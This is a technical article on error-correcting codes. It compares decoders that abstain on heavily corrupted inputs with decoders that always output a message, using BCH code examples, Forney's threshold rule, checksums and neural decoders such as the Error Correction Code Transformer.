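# Abstention versus forced output in learned decoders under heavy input corruption

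## What a decoder can do with a badly damaged input

A decoder recovers a message from a damaged copy of its carrier, which can be a string of bits, a picture or a sound recording. Corruption is any damage to the carrier, including flipped or missing bits, noise, blur and edits. In the extreme case, the input contains no message at all. A spacecraft's radio receiver reconstructs a command after noise has flipped some of its bits. Watermark software reads an owner's identifying number from a photograph that someone has cropped and compressed again. Speech transcription software produces text from a phone call in which traffic noise drowns out some of the words. In a quantum computer, a decoder uses repeated check measurements to work out which errors have affected the qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits).

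Most decoders give similar results under light corruption but differ when little of the input survives. Some then return nothing (abstention), while others return a message for every input (forced output). Coding theorists call abstention an erasure or a decoding failure, machine-learning researchers call it rejection, and quantum-computing researchers call it post-selection or an abort.

### Codewords, distance and the decoding radius

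A sender encodes a message by adding redundancy before transmission, which protects it against errors. A simple code repeats every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The code allows only these two of the eight possible three-bit strings, and they are called codewords. A receiver that gets 010 can detect an error because 010 is not a codeword.

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ: 010 lies at distance 1 from 000 and at distance 2 from 111. A code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords, which is 3 for the threefold repetition. From d follows the decoding radius

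$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

the whole part of (d − 1)/2. If corruption flips at most t bits, the received string is still within t of the codeword that the sender transmitted. Every other codeword is at least d away from that one, hence more than t away from the received string. So up to t errors there is exactly one candidate, and it is the right one.

Beyond t errors this guarantee no longer holds, but a nearest-codeword decoder still returns the codeword at the smallest Hamming distance from the received string, however large that distance is. *On Hard and Soft Decision Decoding of BCH Codes* (2021) gives this as the rule of the maximum-likelihood decoder, which picks the codeword most likely to have produced the received string. The two rules coincide when each bit flips independently with the same probability, below one half. If s codewords, including the correct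 one, are equally near, the decoder still picks one and is wrong with probability 1 − 1/s.

*Improved Decoding Algorithms for Reed-Solomon Codes* (2013) defines a bounded-distance decoder as one that returns the unique codeword within distance t of the received string if there is one, and otherwise declares a failure. Such a decoder abstains when the string falls in a gap between the balls of radius t around the codewords. The threefold repetition code has no gaps, since every three-bit string is within distance 1 of a codeword, so a bounded-distance decoder for it never abstains. Most longer codes do have gaps, often very large ones.

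In practice, the decoder uses algebra to locate errors instead of measuring the distance to every codeword. The University of Victoria's lecture notes *ECE 405/511 Error Control Coding* give the procedure for a code that corrects two errors. The decoder computes two check values from the received bits. If both are zero, it finds no error, and if the second is the cube of the first (in the arithmetic of the code), it corrects a single error. Otherwise, it tries to form a quadratic equation whose two roots mark the damaged positions. If there are two distinct roots, it flips the bits at those positions. If the equation has no such pair of roots, or the first check value is zero and the second is not, then more than two errors have occurred and the decoder corrects nothing. The programmer has to include tests for such failures. *Improved Decoding Algorithms for Reed-Solomon Codes* describes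 algorithms that work as intended when the input is within the correctable distance of a codeword, but sometimes output a string that is not a codeword when it is farther away. Extra conditions detect these malfunctions so that the decoder declares a failure instead.

### Three outcomes

When an input carries a message, the decoder can return the right message, abstain, or return a wrong message as if it were right, which is an undetected error. *Performance of the Bounded Distance Decoder on the AWGN Channel* (Andrews and Dolinar, 2012) gives each outcome its own probability. The paper is motivated by spacecraft commands, where discarding a command is far better than delivering one that has a significant chance of being wrong. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) uses the same three outcomes for decoders that run on faulty hardware in the receiver.

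If an input carries no message, abstention is the correct response, and any message the decoder returns is a false acceptance.

### A code of 64 codewords

A small BCH code illustrates this. It has 64 codewords of 31 bits, each carrying six message bits and 25 redundant ones. BCH codes are named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, who discovered them around 1960. *Low-Complexity Soft-Aided Error-and-Erasure Decoding for Generalized Product Codes* (2026) builds longer codes from BCH components, partly because bounded-distance decoding of BCH codes is efficient.

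The University of Victoria notes show how minimum distance d rises as message bits fall in this family of codes at length 31. A polynomial generates each code, and each added factor in that polynomial removes five message bits. One factor leaves 26 message bits with d = 3, two leave 21 with d = 5, three leave 16 with d = 7, and four leave 11 with d = 11. Five factors leave 6 message bits. The notes' theorem on minimum distance guarantees that d is at least 15 for this last code, and it is exactly 15, so the code can correct up to t = 7 errors.

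The same code can be described without polynomials by reordering the positions, which doesn't change the distances between codewords. Each position has a number from 1 to 31, written in binary with digits worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Five of the six message bits determine which of these digits are selected. The codeword has a 1 at every position whose number has a 1 in an odd number of the selected digits, and a 0 elsewhere. If the sixth message bit is 1, the whole string is inverted. Selecting no digits, without inverting, gives 31 zeros. Selecting only the digit worth 16 and inverting gives ones at positions 1 to 15 and zeros at positions 16 to 31.

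*Notes on Reed-Muller Codes* (2009) gives the number of ones in each codeword of a 32-bit code that differs from this one by an added parity bit: one codeword has no ones, 62 have sixteen, and one has thirty-two. Removing the parity bit leaves each codeword of the 31-bit code with 31 others at distance 15, 31 at distance 16, and one at distance 31. The parity bit raises d from 15 to 16, but t stays at 7 because 15/2 rounds down to 7. In general, adding a parity bit to a BCH code of odd minimum distance lets a decoder fill in one more missing bit but not correct one more flipped bit.

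If the sender transmits the codeword of 31 zeros and noise flips the five bits at positions 5, 6, 7, 9 and 20, the received string is at distance 5 from the transmitted codeword. Every other codeword is at least 15 from the transmitted one, so it must be at least 10 from the received string. The closest is at distance 11, and both decoders return the right message.

If the noise flips six more bits, at positions 10 to 14 and 27, the received word is 11 bits away from the transmitted codeword. It is 8 bits away from the codeword with ones at positions 1 to 15, because nine of the eleven flips fall on that codeword's ones, leaving six ones unmatched, and the other two flips fall outside those positions. Every other codeword is at least 9 bits away. The nearest-codeword decoder therefore returns a wrong message, while the bounded-distance decoder finds no codeword within 7 bits and abstains.

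The bounded-distance decoder can still output the wrong codeword at eleven flips. If one flip is at position 15 instead of position 27, the received word is 6 away from that codeword, which is inside the radius.

| Flipped positions | Distance to the right codeword | Distance to the nearest wrong codeword | Nearest-codeword decoder | Bounded-distance decoder, t = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 9, 20 | 5 | 11 | right message | right message |
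| 5, 6, 7, 9–14, 20, 27 | 11 | 8 | undetected error | abstention |
| 5, 6, 7, 9–15, 20 | 11 | 6 | undetected error | undetected error |

The last row is the unusual one. There are 84,672,315 ways to flip eleven bits out of 31, and 5,390,931 of them, about 6.4%, land within 7 of a wrong codeword. On the other 93.6% the bounded-distance decoder abstains. (An input that never carried a message can also land inside a ball by chance, so false acceptances happen too.)

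Abstention also loses messages that a decoder could have recovered. At eight flips, the bounded-distance decoder abstains on about 97.5% of the patterns and returns a wrong message on the rest. But for at least 92% of all eight-flip patterns, the transmitted codeword is still the single nearest one, so a nearest-codeword decoder returns it. Which decoder does better depends on how heavy the corruption usually is and how much harm a wrong message does.

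The two rules are opposite ends of a range set by the decoder's radius. Andrews and Dolinar make the radius adjustable (they work with real-valued signals and straight-line distance, but the idea also applies here). They let it exceed half the minimum distance, and when several codewords fall inside it, the decoder returns the closest. As the radius grows, abstentions disappear and the decoder approaches maximum likelihood. In the example, raising the radius from 7 to 8 turns the abstention in the second row into an undetected error.

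### Coverage and selective risk

Readers cannot tell from an error rate alone which of these behaviours a decoder has. Suppose ten damaged inputs each carry a message. One decoder returns seven right messages and three wrong ones. A second returns seven right and one wrong, and abstains on the other two. If anything other than the right message counts as an error, both have an error rate of 30%. Andrews and Dolinar's total word error rate adds undetected errors and failures together in this way, so they also calculate the undetected errors separately.

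Conventions for counting abstentions also differ. *On Hard and Soft Decision Decoding of BCH Codes* estimates a lower bound on the error rate of a maximum-likelihood decoder by assuming that such a decoder would have been right wherever the decoder under test gave no answer. This is reasonable for a lower bound, but it means that an abstention counts as a success when calculating the bound and as an error when calculating the tested decoder's own error rate.

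Coverage and selective risk measure abstention and error separately. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the decoder returns an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The first decoder has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 3/10, or 30%. The second has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 1/8, or 12.5%. Multiplying coverage by one minus the selective risk gives the share of all inputs decoded correctly, which is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7 for the second decoder.

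Coverage, the fraction of inputs a decoder answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those answers, are not much use separately. A decoder that answers one input in ten and is always right has a selective risk of zero, but few users would want it. If a decoder never answers, its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by.

### Designed and trained decoders

The decoders discussed so far are designed, meaning that someone derived their rules from the structure of the code. A trained decoder is a model, usually a neural network, whose parameters an optimisation procedure has fitted to examples of damaged inputs paired with the messages they should yield. Training is the practical route for images and speech, where there is often no neatly structured code to exploit. But both kinds of decoder also exist for the same codes. For ordinary linear binary codes, the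 Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, lists both Slepian's standard array, a hand-designed method that uses a table, and decoders based on deep learning.

Whether a decoder was designed or trained does not determine whether it can abstain, although in practice designed decoders usually do and trained ones usually do not. The maximum-likelihood decoder is fully designed, yet it always answers. According to the Error Correction Zoo, maximum-likelihood decoding is practical for the first-order Reed-Muller codes, the family that includes the 32-bit relative of the example. Some designed decoders that do abstain have no fixed radius. Andrews and Dolinar give the example of decoders for low-density parity-check codes, which work by repeated rounds of local checks. These decoders detect most of their own errors, and an engineer can make them abstain more or less often by changing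 the number of rounds.

Trained decoders can also be built either to abstain or to always output a message. A network for the 31-bit code might have 31 inputs and six outputs, one per message bit. Each output is a number between 0 and 1, which the software rounds to the nearer of the two. Because of this rounding step, the network produces a six-bit message for any 31-bit input, so its output is forced. The same network can abstain, without retraining, if a rule is added to withhold the message whenever any of the six numbers is too close to one half.

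## Setting the point at which a designed decoder falls silent

The radius of a bounded-distance decoder limits how many flipped bits it will repair and also determines what share of all possible inputs it will accept. That share matters most when the input retains nothing of the message.

### Bounded-distance decoding step by step

The procedure for correcting two errors extends to BCH codes with any decoding radius t. A typical decoder works like this:

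1. It computes 2t check values from the received bits. If all of them are zero, the string is already a codeword and the decoder returns its message.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the lowest-degree polynomial that is consistent with the check values. The degree is the number of bits to flip. If it is more than t, the decoder abstains.
3. It tests every position in the block to see whether it corresponds to a root of the polynomial. Each root marks one damaged bit.
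4. If there are fewer distinct roots than the degree requires, the decoder abstains. If there are enough, it flips the bits at those positions.
5. It recomputes the check values and returns the message only if they are now all zero.

For the 31-bit code with 64 codewords, this means 14 check values and at most seven flips.

### How much pure noise gets through

Suppose every received bit is a fair coin toss, so that all 2ⁿ strings of length n are equally likely. A code with k message bits has 2ᵏ codewords, each at the centre of a ball that holds every string within distance t. The balls don't overlap, because t is less than half the minimum distance. The chance that the decoder accepts noise is therefore the number of codewords times the size of a ball, divided by the number of strings:

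$$P_{\text{accept}} = \frac{2^k \sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{n}{i}}{2^n}.$$

| BCH code | t | Codewords | Strings per ball | Possible strings | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits, 5 of message | 3 | 32 | 576 | 32,768 | 56% |
| 31 bits, 6 of message | 7 | 64 | 3,572,224 | 2.15 × 10⁹ | 10.6% |
| 63 bits, 7 of message | 15 | 128 | 1.73 × 10¹⁴ | 9.22 × 10¹⁸ | 0.24% |

A decoder that can abstain may still do so rarely. The 15-bit code's decoder returns a message for more than half of all random strings. The decoders for the longer codes do so for far fewer, but only a ninth of the bits in the 63-bit code carry the message, compared with a third in the 15-bit code.

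A code that corrects more errors can also accept more noise. Among the BCH codes of length 31, the one with 16 message bits and t = 3 accepts 15.2% of random strings, while the one with 11 message bits and t = 5 accepts 19.7%. The second code accepts more because it corrects about 41 times as many strings to each codeword but has only 32 times fewer codewords.

In a perfect code, the balls fill the whole space, so the formula gives exactly 1 and a decoder with the full radius never abstains. The threefold repetition code is perfect, as are the 31-bit Hamming code, with 26 message bits and t = 1, and the 23-bit Golay code, with 4,096 codewords and t = 3. To make such a decoder abstain, the designer has to reduce its radius. With a radius of 0, the Hamming decoder corrects no errors and accepts 2²⁶/2³¹, or 3.1%, of random strings.

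The formula assumes that received bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, but real failures are often less random. The all-zeros string is a codeword of every linear code, including every BCH code, so if a disconnected receiver outputs zeros, the decoder always accepts them, at distance 0. A designer can guard against this by having the sender invert a fixed pattern of bits, which the receiver inverts back before decoding.

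### The 31-bit code from light damage to pure noise

Now suppose the sender did transmit one of the 64 codewords and the noise destroyed it completely. The nearest-codeword decoder still returns one of the 64 messages, which is right by luck 1.6% of the time and wrong 98.4% of the time. The bounded-distance decoder abstains on 89.4% of inputs, returns a wrong message on 10.5%, and is right by luck on 0.17%.

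For lighter damage, let each bit flip independently with probability p. The decoder is right whenever at most seven bits flip. For undetected errors, take a wrong codeword at distance w from the transmitted one. If i of the flips fall on the w positions where the two differ and j fall elsewhere, the received string is at distance w − i + j from the wrong codeword. The probability of landing in its ball is

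$$P_w = \sum_{w-i+j\,\le\,7} \binom{w}{i}\binom{31-w}{j}\,p^{\,i+j}(1-p)^{31-i-j}.$$

Summed over the 63 wrong codewords, the undetected error rate is 31P₁₅ + 31P₁₆ + P₃₁.

| Flip rate | Right message | Undetected error | Abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.04% | 0.03% | 0.93% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 73.00% | 1.02% | 25.98% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 24.48% | 4.45% | 71.07% | 15.4% |
| 50% (pure noise) | 0.17% | 10.48% | 89.35% | 98.4% |

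As corruption increases, the decoder abstains on most of the messages it can't recover. But the answers it still gives are also wrong more often, and under pure noise the same share of them is wrong as with the nearest-codeword decoder. The radius limits how many wrong messages the decoder delivers, but it doesn't keep the delivered messages reliable. Someone who sees only the answers can tell a 10% flip rate from pure noise only by how few answers there are.

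At intermediate damage, abstaining means losing many messages that a forced guess would get right. At a flip rate of 20%, the nearest-codeword decoder returns the right message at least 87% of the time, a bound found by counting the patterns of eight and nine flips that leave the transmitted codeword nearest. The bounded-distance decoder returns the right message only 73% of the time, but its undetected error rate is 1%, while the nearest-codeword decoder's may be as high as 13%.

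### Choosing a smaller radius

Nothing forces the decoder to use its full radius. The same code at a flip rate of 20% gives:

| Radius | Right message | Undetected error | Abstention | Pure noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73.0% | 1.02% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 57.1% | 0.16% | 42.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 0.02% | 60.7% | 0.62% |

Lowering the cutoff from 7 to 5 cuts undetected errors by a factor of about 50 but loses nearly half of the correctly decoded messages. At a flip rate of 10%, the share of messages decoded correctly falls only from 99.0% to 91.7%.

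In *Confusions and Erasures of Error-Bounded Block Decoders with Finite Blocklength*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider real-valued signals with Gaussian noise. They state that, for a fixed code and noise level, a larger decoding radius lowers the total error rate and the abstention rate but raises the undetected error rate. They choose the radius so that noise moves the received signal farther than the radius from the transmitted codeword with a target probability ε.

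The same method works in bits, with a second condition for noise. Suppose an engineer wants to lose at most 1% of messages at a flip rate of 10%, and to accept at most 1% of pure noise. With the 31-bit code, the first condition requires a radius of at least 7 (a radius of 6 loses 3.1%), while the second requires a radius of 5 or less. No radius meets both, so the engineer needs another code. The 63-bit code with t = 15 accepts 0.24% of noise, and more than 15 flips occur in only about 0.04% of blocks, but its rate is lower.

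Han and colleagues conclude that undetected errors are negligible next to abstentions in practical short codes, especially for longer blocks and stronger signals. Network protocols already assume this when they treat every failed block as missing, which relies on the decoder to detect the failure. The 10% row above is consistent with this conclusion, with about 35 abstentions for each undetected error, but the ratio falls to 16 at a flip rate of 30% and below 9 in pure noise. The size of the gap that the paper calculates between the two rates is also doubtful, because its formula for the distance between codewords, read literally, can put two of them farther apart than the diameter of the sphere on which both lie. That would make undetected errors look too rare. The rule about the radius doesn't depend on this formula.

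### Adding a checksum

*Code Design for Short Blocks* (2016) names two ways to add abstention to a decoder that always returns a codeword: an outer error-detection code and a threshold test after decoding.

The usual outer code is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). Before encoding, the sender computes r check bits from the message and appends them. After decoding, the receiver recomputes them and discards the message if they don't match. If the decoder returns a wrong message, its check bits match by accident with probability about 2⁻ʳ, or 1 in 64 for six bits and 1 in 2,048 for eleven.

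Check bits take up room that the code could have used for correction. Sauter, Kislal and colleagues (2025) quantify this with a bound in *Undetected Error Probability in the Short Blocklength Regime*. With k message bits and r check bits, the inner code has to carry k + r bits in the same block length, which raises the bound on the total error rate. The bound on the undetected error rate is that total times 2⁻ʳ. A 10,000-bit packet can easily fit 24 check bits, but a 64-bit block with 42 message bits has only 22 bits left.

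The 31-bit codes show that adding a checksum can have much the same effect as reducing the decoding radius. One design adds five check bits to six message bits and encodes all eleven with the BCH code that has t = 5. The decoder accepts 19.7% of random strings and the checksum passes 1 in 32 of those, so 0.62% get through. The six-bit BCH code with its radius cut to 5 accepts exactly the same fraction, because both designs have 64 valid codewords with balls of radius 5 around them. The six-bit code's codewords are already at least 15 apart, and no linear checksum at this length can do better. Here the checksum gives no more protection than the smaller radius, though it's often easier to add to an existing system.

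The figure of 2⁻ʳ also assumes that the checksum tests a single candidate. Many modern decoders produce a list and return the most likely candidate that passes, and every further candidate is another chance of an accidental match. *Design, Performance, and Complexity of CRC-Aided List Decoding* (2023) shows how much this matters with an 11-bit CRC. When the maximum list size was small, almost all errors were abstentions. When it was large, almost all of them were undetected, even though the total error rate had fallen. The 24-bit CRC from the 5G mobile standard let no undetected error through in 300 simulated error events, but its total error rate was significantly worse. (Zero in 300 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1%, so the simulation can't confirm anything near 2⁻²⁴.)

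### Forney's rule

Distance to the nearest codeword omits useful information about how close the other codewords are. A string at distance 8 from one codeword and 11 from the next can be decoded much more reliably than a string at distance 8 from two codewords, but a bounded-distance decoder with radius 7 abstains on both.

In 1968 the information theorist G. David Forney gave a rule that takes the competitors into account. Let P(y | x) be the likelihood of codeword x, meaning the probability that the channel turns x into the received string y. The decoder accepts x only if

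$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x' \neq x} P(y \mid x')} \ \ge\ A, \qquad A = 2^{nT},$$

where the sum runs over all the other codewords and the threshold T is zero or more. If no codeword passes, it abstains. When A is greater than 1, at most one codeword can pass. Hayashi and Tan (2014), in *Asymmetric Evaluations of Erasure and Undetected Error Probabilities*, describe this as a generalisation of the likelihood-ratio test, the standard optimal test between two hypotheses.

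The argument for its optimality is short. Merhav and Feder (2018), in *Universal Decoding With an Erasure Option*, replace the two error rates with one weighted sum: the undetected error rate plus c times the total error rate, with c = 1/A. An abstention then costs c, and a wrong message costs 1 + c because it counts under both headings. Consider one received string, and let q be the probability that the best codeword is the transmitted one. Abstaining costs c. Answering costs (1 + c)(1 − q) on average. Answering is at least as cheap when

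$$\frac{q}{1-q} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c} = A,$$

and if all messages are equally likely beforehand, q/(1 − q) is exactly Forney's ratio. The rule therefore makes the cheapest choice for every received string, and so it minimises the weighted sum as a whole. A decoder with fewer undetected errors and also a lower total error rate would have a smaller sum, which is impossible. For a given code and a known channel, no other rule gives a better trade.

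In the earlier example, the bounded-distance decoder abstained on a string with eleven flips whose nearest codeword, at distance 8, was wrong. Three codewords, including the right one, are at distance 11, five are at distance 12, and the rest are farther away. At a flip rate of 20%, each additional bit of distance divides a codeword's probability by four. The nearest codeword is therefore about 13 times as likely as the other 63 combined, so q is 92.9%. A decoder with A = 9 accepts the nearest codeword and makes an undetected error, while a decoder with A = 19 abstains.

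Eleven flips are rare at that flip rate, and most strings like this one come from the nearer codeword, so the error isn't a defect of the rule. The bounded-distance decoder avoids it only because it also abstains on all the similar strings that do come from the nearer codeword. If the flip rate is 30%, the ratio for the same string falls to 1.7 and q to 62%, so the rule abstains even at A = 9.

Forney also calculated how fast error rates fall as the block length n grows. For randomly chosen codes, his bound on the total error rate, which counts abstentions as errors, falls as 2 to the power −nE₁, where E₁ depends on the channel, the rate and T. The bound on the undetected error rate is smaller by a factor of 2ⁿᵀ. Raising T widens this gap but lowers E₁, so the bound on the total error rate falls more slowly.

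Hayashi and Tan study codes whose rate approaches the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. In one such regime, as the block length n grows, the total error rate approaches a constant while the undetected error rate shrinks towards zero at least as fast as an exponential in −√n. So a code can run so close to capacity that it often fails, but nearly all of its failures are abstentions.

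### Thresholds on the probability of the whole block

Forney's condition is the same as requiring q to be at least A/(1 + A). In its modern form, the decoder accepts a block only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds 1 − ε. A threshold of ε = 0.1 corresponds to A = 9, and ε = 0.005 to A = 199. (Thresholds on a trained decoder's confidence look the same, but there the probability comes from the model and not from a known code and channel.)

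The sum over all codewords is trivial to compute when there are 64, but a code with 42 message bits has about 4.4 trillion. A list decoder finds only a handful of candidates, and summing over those alone makes it overconfident. If the list has one entry, the estimated probability of that entry is always 1.

*Soft-Output Successive Cancellation List Decoding* (Yuan, Duffy and Médard, 2024) estimates the missing part of the total for polar codes and related codes. The decoder decides the bits of a block one at a time and keeps the L most probable partial sequences. Some bits, called frozen bits, follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule that the receiver knows. When the decoder drops a branch with f frozen bits still to come, it adds 2⁻ᶠ of the branch's probability to the total, on the assumption that each frozen bit rules out half of the remaining probability. The decoder already computes these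 branch probabilities, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

They tested the threshold on blocks of 64 bits with 42 message bits, using a Reed-Muller-type code without any checksum. The comparison was with a 5G polar code that carried the same 42 bits plus a CRC:

| Compared with | List size L | Threshold ε | Bits the polar code must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit CRC | 4 | 0.1 | 48 of 64 |
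| 11-bit CRC | 8 | 0.005 | 53 of 64 |

In both settings, the threshold decoder had lower total and undetected error rates. Part of the gain comes from the different code rather than the threshold, since the Reed-Muller type does better than the 5G polar code under near-optimal decoding.

The paper also tests its probability estimates for single bits. For a 32-bit code with 26 message bits, a list of four and a very noisy channel (0 dB), decisions based on the new estimates got 9.37% of bits wrong, compared with 9.35% for the exact calculation and 10.28% for a common approximation that uses only the best candidates. The estimate for whole blocks was accurate when the frozen bits depended on earlier message bits, but generally inaccurate when they were set to zero.

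If the estimates are accurate, every accepted block has less than an ε chance of being wrong, so ε is an upper limit on selective risk. Yuan and colleagues also describe ε as a limit on the ratio of undetected errors to all errors, which is a different quantity. For example, if every block has a 95% chance of being right and ε is 0.1, the decoder accepts everything. Its selective risk is 5%, but all of its errors are undetected, so the ratio is 100%.

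A related family of decoders guesses the noise instead of the message. It tries noise patterns from the most to the least probable, removes each from the received string, and stops when the result is a codeword. With independent flips and a limit of seven flips per guess, this is bounded-distance decoding again, because the 3,572,224 patterns it may try correspond to the strings within seven flips of the received one. *Tail-Calibrated Soft-Output GRAND for Finite-Memory Noise-Effect Posteriors* (Razeghi, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with an estimate of the chance that the transmitted codeword isn't among those found so far. It calculates this estimate by multiplying the total probability of the untried patterns by the share of them that would lead to a codeword in a random code. The method covers noise that comes in bursts, where flips are not independent. Its guarantee on the loss from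 stopping early holds only if the assumed noise model is correct.

### When the decoder does not know the channel

That condition applies to Forney's rule too. The string with eleven flips had a q of 92.9% at one flip rate and 62% at another, so a decoder that assumes a rate of 20% when the true rate is 30% will accept blocks it should discard. Such assumptions are most likely to be wrong under heavy corruption.

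Sauter and colleagues compared a CRC with a Forney-type threshold on short polar codes. When the receiver knew the channel, the threshold did better at short block lengths, but its advantage vanished as blocks grew. The CRC did better on a channel with random phase shifts that the receiver could only estimate. A checksum depends only on the decoded bits, so a wrong estimate of the noise level doesn't affect the check itself. This seems like a good reason to keep one where conditions are unpredictable, even though it is less efficient in theory.

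Some rules need no knowledge of the channel. Merhav and Feder keep Forney's ratio but score each codeword under whichever possible channel gives it the highest weighted score, with weights chosen so that easy and hard channels are compared fairly. Their decoder is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of Forney's exponent E₁ on every channel in the family, and it keeps the full extra factor for undetected errors.

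Elkayam and Feder (2026), in *Universal Decoding via the Pairwise Error Probability*, score each candidate by a different number, the probability that a randomly drawn codeword would fit the received string at least as well. This probability has the same meaning whatever the channel, so the decoder can compare scores computed under different assumptions. The decoder abstains unless the best candidate's score is low enough that a chance match across all the codewords is unlikely by a chosen margin, and is also lower than the runner-up's score by the same margin.

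For the 31-bit code with independent flips, the first test is the noise-acceptance formula. A random string is within distance δ of the received one with probability V(δ)/2³¹, where V(δ) is the number of strings within distance δ of any given string. Multiplying by the 64 codewords gives 10.6% at distance 7 and 34% at distance 8. With a margin of 9, the limit is 1/9, or 11.1%, so the decoder abstains beyond distance 7 whatever the flip rate. The second test makes the decoder stricter than a bounded-distance decoder when another codeword is nearly as close.

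Elkayam and Feder prove that one such decoder works for a whole family of channels. On each channel, its rates of abstention and undetected error fall at least as fast as those guaranteed for the best decoder in a reference set under the same two tests. Those guarantees are in general weaker than Forney's optimum. Elkayam and Feder cite an earlier result that no decoder can reach Forney's exponents on every channel without information about which channel is in use. The theorems concern rates of decay for long blocks, so an engineer can't use them to predict how a 31-bit code will perform and still has to count its abstentions and undetected errors.

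## Finding out why a trained decoder answers anyway

A trained decoder may return a message for pure noise because its output format has no option for "no message", because training did not reward abstention, because the training inputs were only mildly corrupted, or because it fills gaps with whatever is most common. Several of these causes often occur together, but they need different repairs, so each is worth testing for. A neural decoder for error-correcting codes shows the first three clearly. The last matters most for decoders that produce text, sound or images.

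### Inside the Error Correction Code Transformer

Choukroun and Wolf (2022), in *Error Correction Code Transformer*, adapted the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to decoding. Their decoder (ECCT for short) belongs to a family called syndrome-based neural decoding, which Bennatan, Choukroun and Kisilev introduced in 2018. It works like this:

1. The sender transmits each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Noise shifts every value, so the receiver gets n real numbers.
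2. The receiver makes a hard decision on each number: positive becomes 0, negative becomes 1. It then runs the code's n − k parity checks on these bits. Each check adds up a fixed set of bits and passes if the sum is even. The list of results is the syndrome.
3. The network takes in the n magnitudes, without their signs, and the n − k check results. For a 64-bit code with 32 message bits, that makes 96 numbers.
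4. It outputs one score per bit. The score predicts the "multiplicative noise", the factor by which the channel multiplied the transmitted value. A negative factor means that the noise flipped the sign.
5. The software multiplies each score by the received number and makes a hard decision on the product.

If the receiver gets +0.2 and the network outputs a score of −1.3, their product is negative, so the decoder sets the bit to 1. A score of −0.01 gives the same bit because the product is still negative.

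Leaving out the signs makes the network treat all codewords alike. A codeword passes every check, so the failed checks depend only on which bits flipped and not on the message. Choukroun and Wolf could therefore train the network on the all-zeros codeword alone. Leaving out the signs also loses no information that an optimal decoder needs. *Leveraging Code Automorphisms for Improved Syndrome-Based Neural Decoding* (Le Bidan, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that each syndrome is compatible with 2ᵏ patterns of flips, and that the most likely pattern is the one whose flipped positions have the smallest total magnitude.

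The code also limits communication inside the network, where two bit positions can exchange information directly only if they share a parity check. A position with a small magnitude starts with a weak internal signal. *Cross-Attention Message-Passing Transformers for Code-Agnostic Decoding in 6G Networks* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, CrossMPT, that changes this internal design but keeps the same inputs and final hard decision.

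### No output for "nothing"

The final hard decision is enough to force an output. *Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the sign of zero as positive, so even a score of exactly zero becomes a bit. Decoders that score whole messages use an argmax, which picks the highest-scoring message even if its score is very low or the other scores are very close.

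The format of a decoder's output reveals little about whether its training succeeded. In *Score Based Error Correcting Code Decoder*, Helvits and Nachmani (2026) built a decoder that removes noise in small steps and normally receives the signal with its signs. When they gave it only magnitudes and the syndrome, it learned to predict almost no noise. On a 31-bit code with 16 message bits at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 dB, it got about 5.3% of bits wrong, compared with 0.07% for the normal version. Noise at that level flips about 5.4% of the bits before any decoding, so this decoder corrected essentially nothing, even though it still returned a word for every input.

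One way to test for this cause is to run the decoder on zeros and on pure noise, record the scores before the sign or argmax, and compare them with the scores for lightly damaged inputs. If the scores are much weaker for noise, the last step is discarding the information needed to abstain, and a threshold on the scores can produce abstentions without retraining. If the scores stay strong, the problem is in the loss or the training data.

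### A loss that gives abstention no value

Training adjusts ECCT to reduce the binary cross-entropy, summed over the bits. If the network assigns probability p to a bit having flipped, that bit adds −log p to the loss when it did flip and −log(1 − p) when it didn't. On pure noise, each bit is as likely to have flipped as not, so p = 1/2, which corresponds to a score of zero, minimizes the expected loss. If training includes such hopeless inputs, the loss therefore favors uncertain scores on them, but it has no term that favors withholding the word.

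Adding an output for "no message" doesn't solve this by itself. A decoder for the 31-bit code could score each of the 64 messages plus a 65th option, abstention. If every training example carries a message, the 65th option is never the right answer. Cross-entropy is then lowest when its probability is zero, so the network learns never to abstain. The designer has to add examples labelled "no message" or use a loss that is lower for abstaining than for a wrong answer.

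Error rates that count an abstention as an error have the same gap. An abstention adds 1 to the error count, while a guess that is right with probability q adds 1 − q on average, which is never more than 1. A decoder optimised for this measure should therefore guess every time, even on pure noise.

The training labels can also reinforce forced output. Le Bidan and colleagues ran a near-maximum-likelihood decoder on each training input and trained ECCT to reproduce its estimate of which bits had flipped. This suits their aim of matching maximum-likelihood accuracy, but that decoder answers every input, so every training example has a definite answer, even when that answer is wrong.

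Researchers can test for this cause by calculating the training objective twice on the same batch of pure noise, once with the decoder's guesses and once with every answer withheld. If the second value is undefined, or no better than the first, training couldn't have taught the decoder to abstain.

### Networks that need no training

A better-trained decoder wouldn't learn when to stop answering. Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues (2024) show why in *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders*. They studied a network with n inputs and one output per codeword. Each output connects, with weight 1, only to the inputs where its codeword has a 1. The sender transmits a 1 as +1 and a 0 as −1, and each output adds up the numbers received at its codeword's ones. Yuan and colleagues prove that the largest output always belongs to the maximum-likelihood codeword.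 The network needs no training because its weights are the codewords. For a seven-bit Hamming code with 16 codewords, it has 56 connections, while the trained design it replaces has 161.

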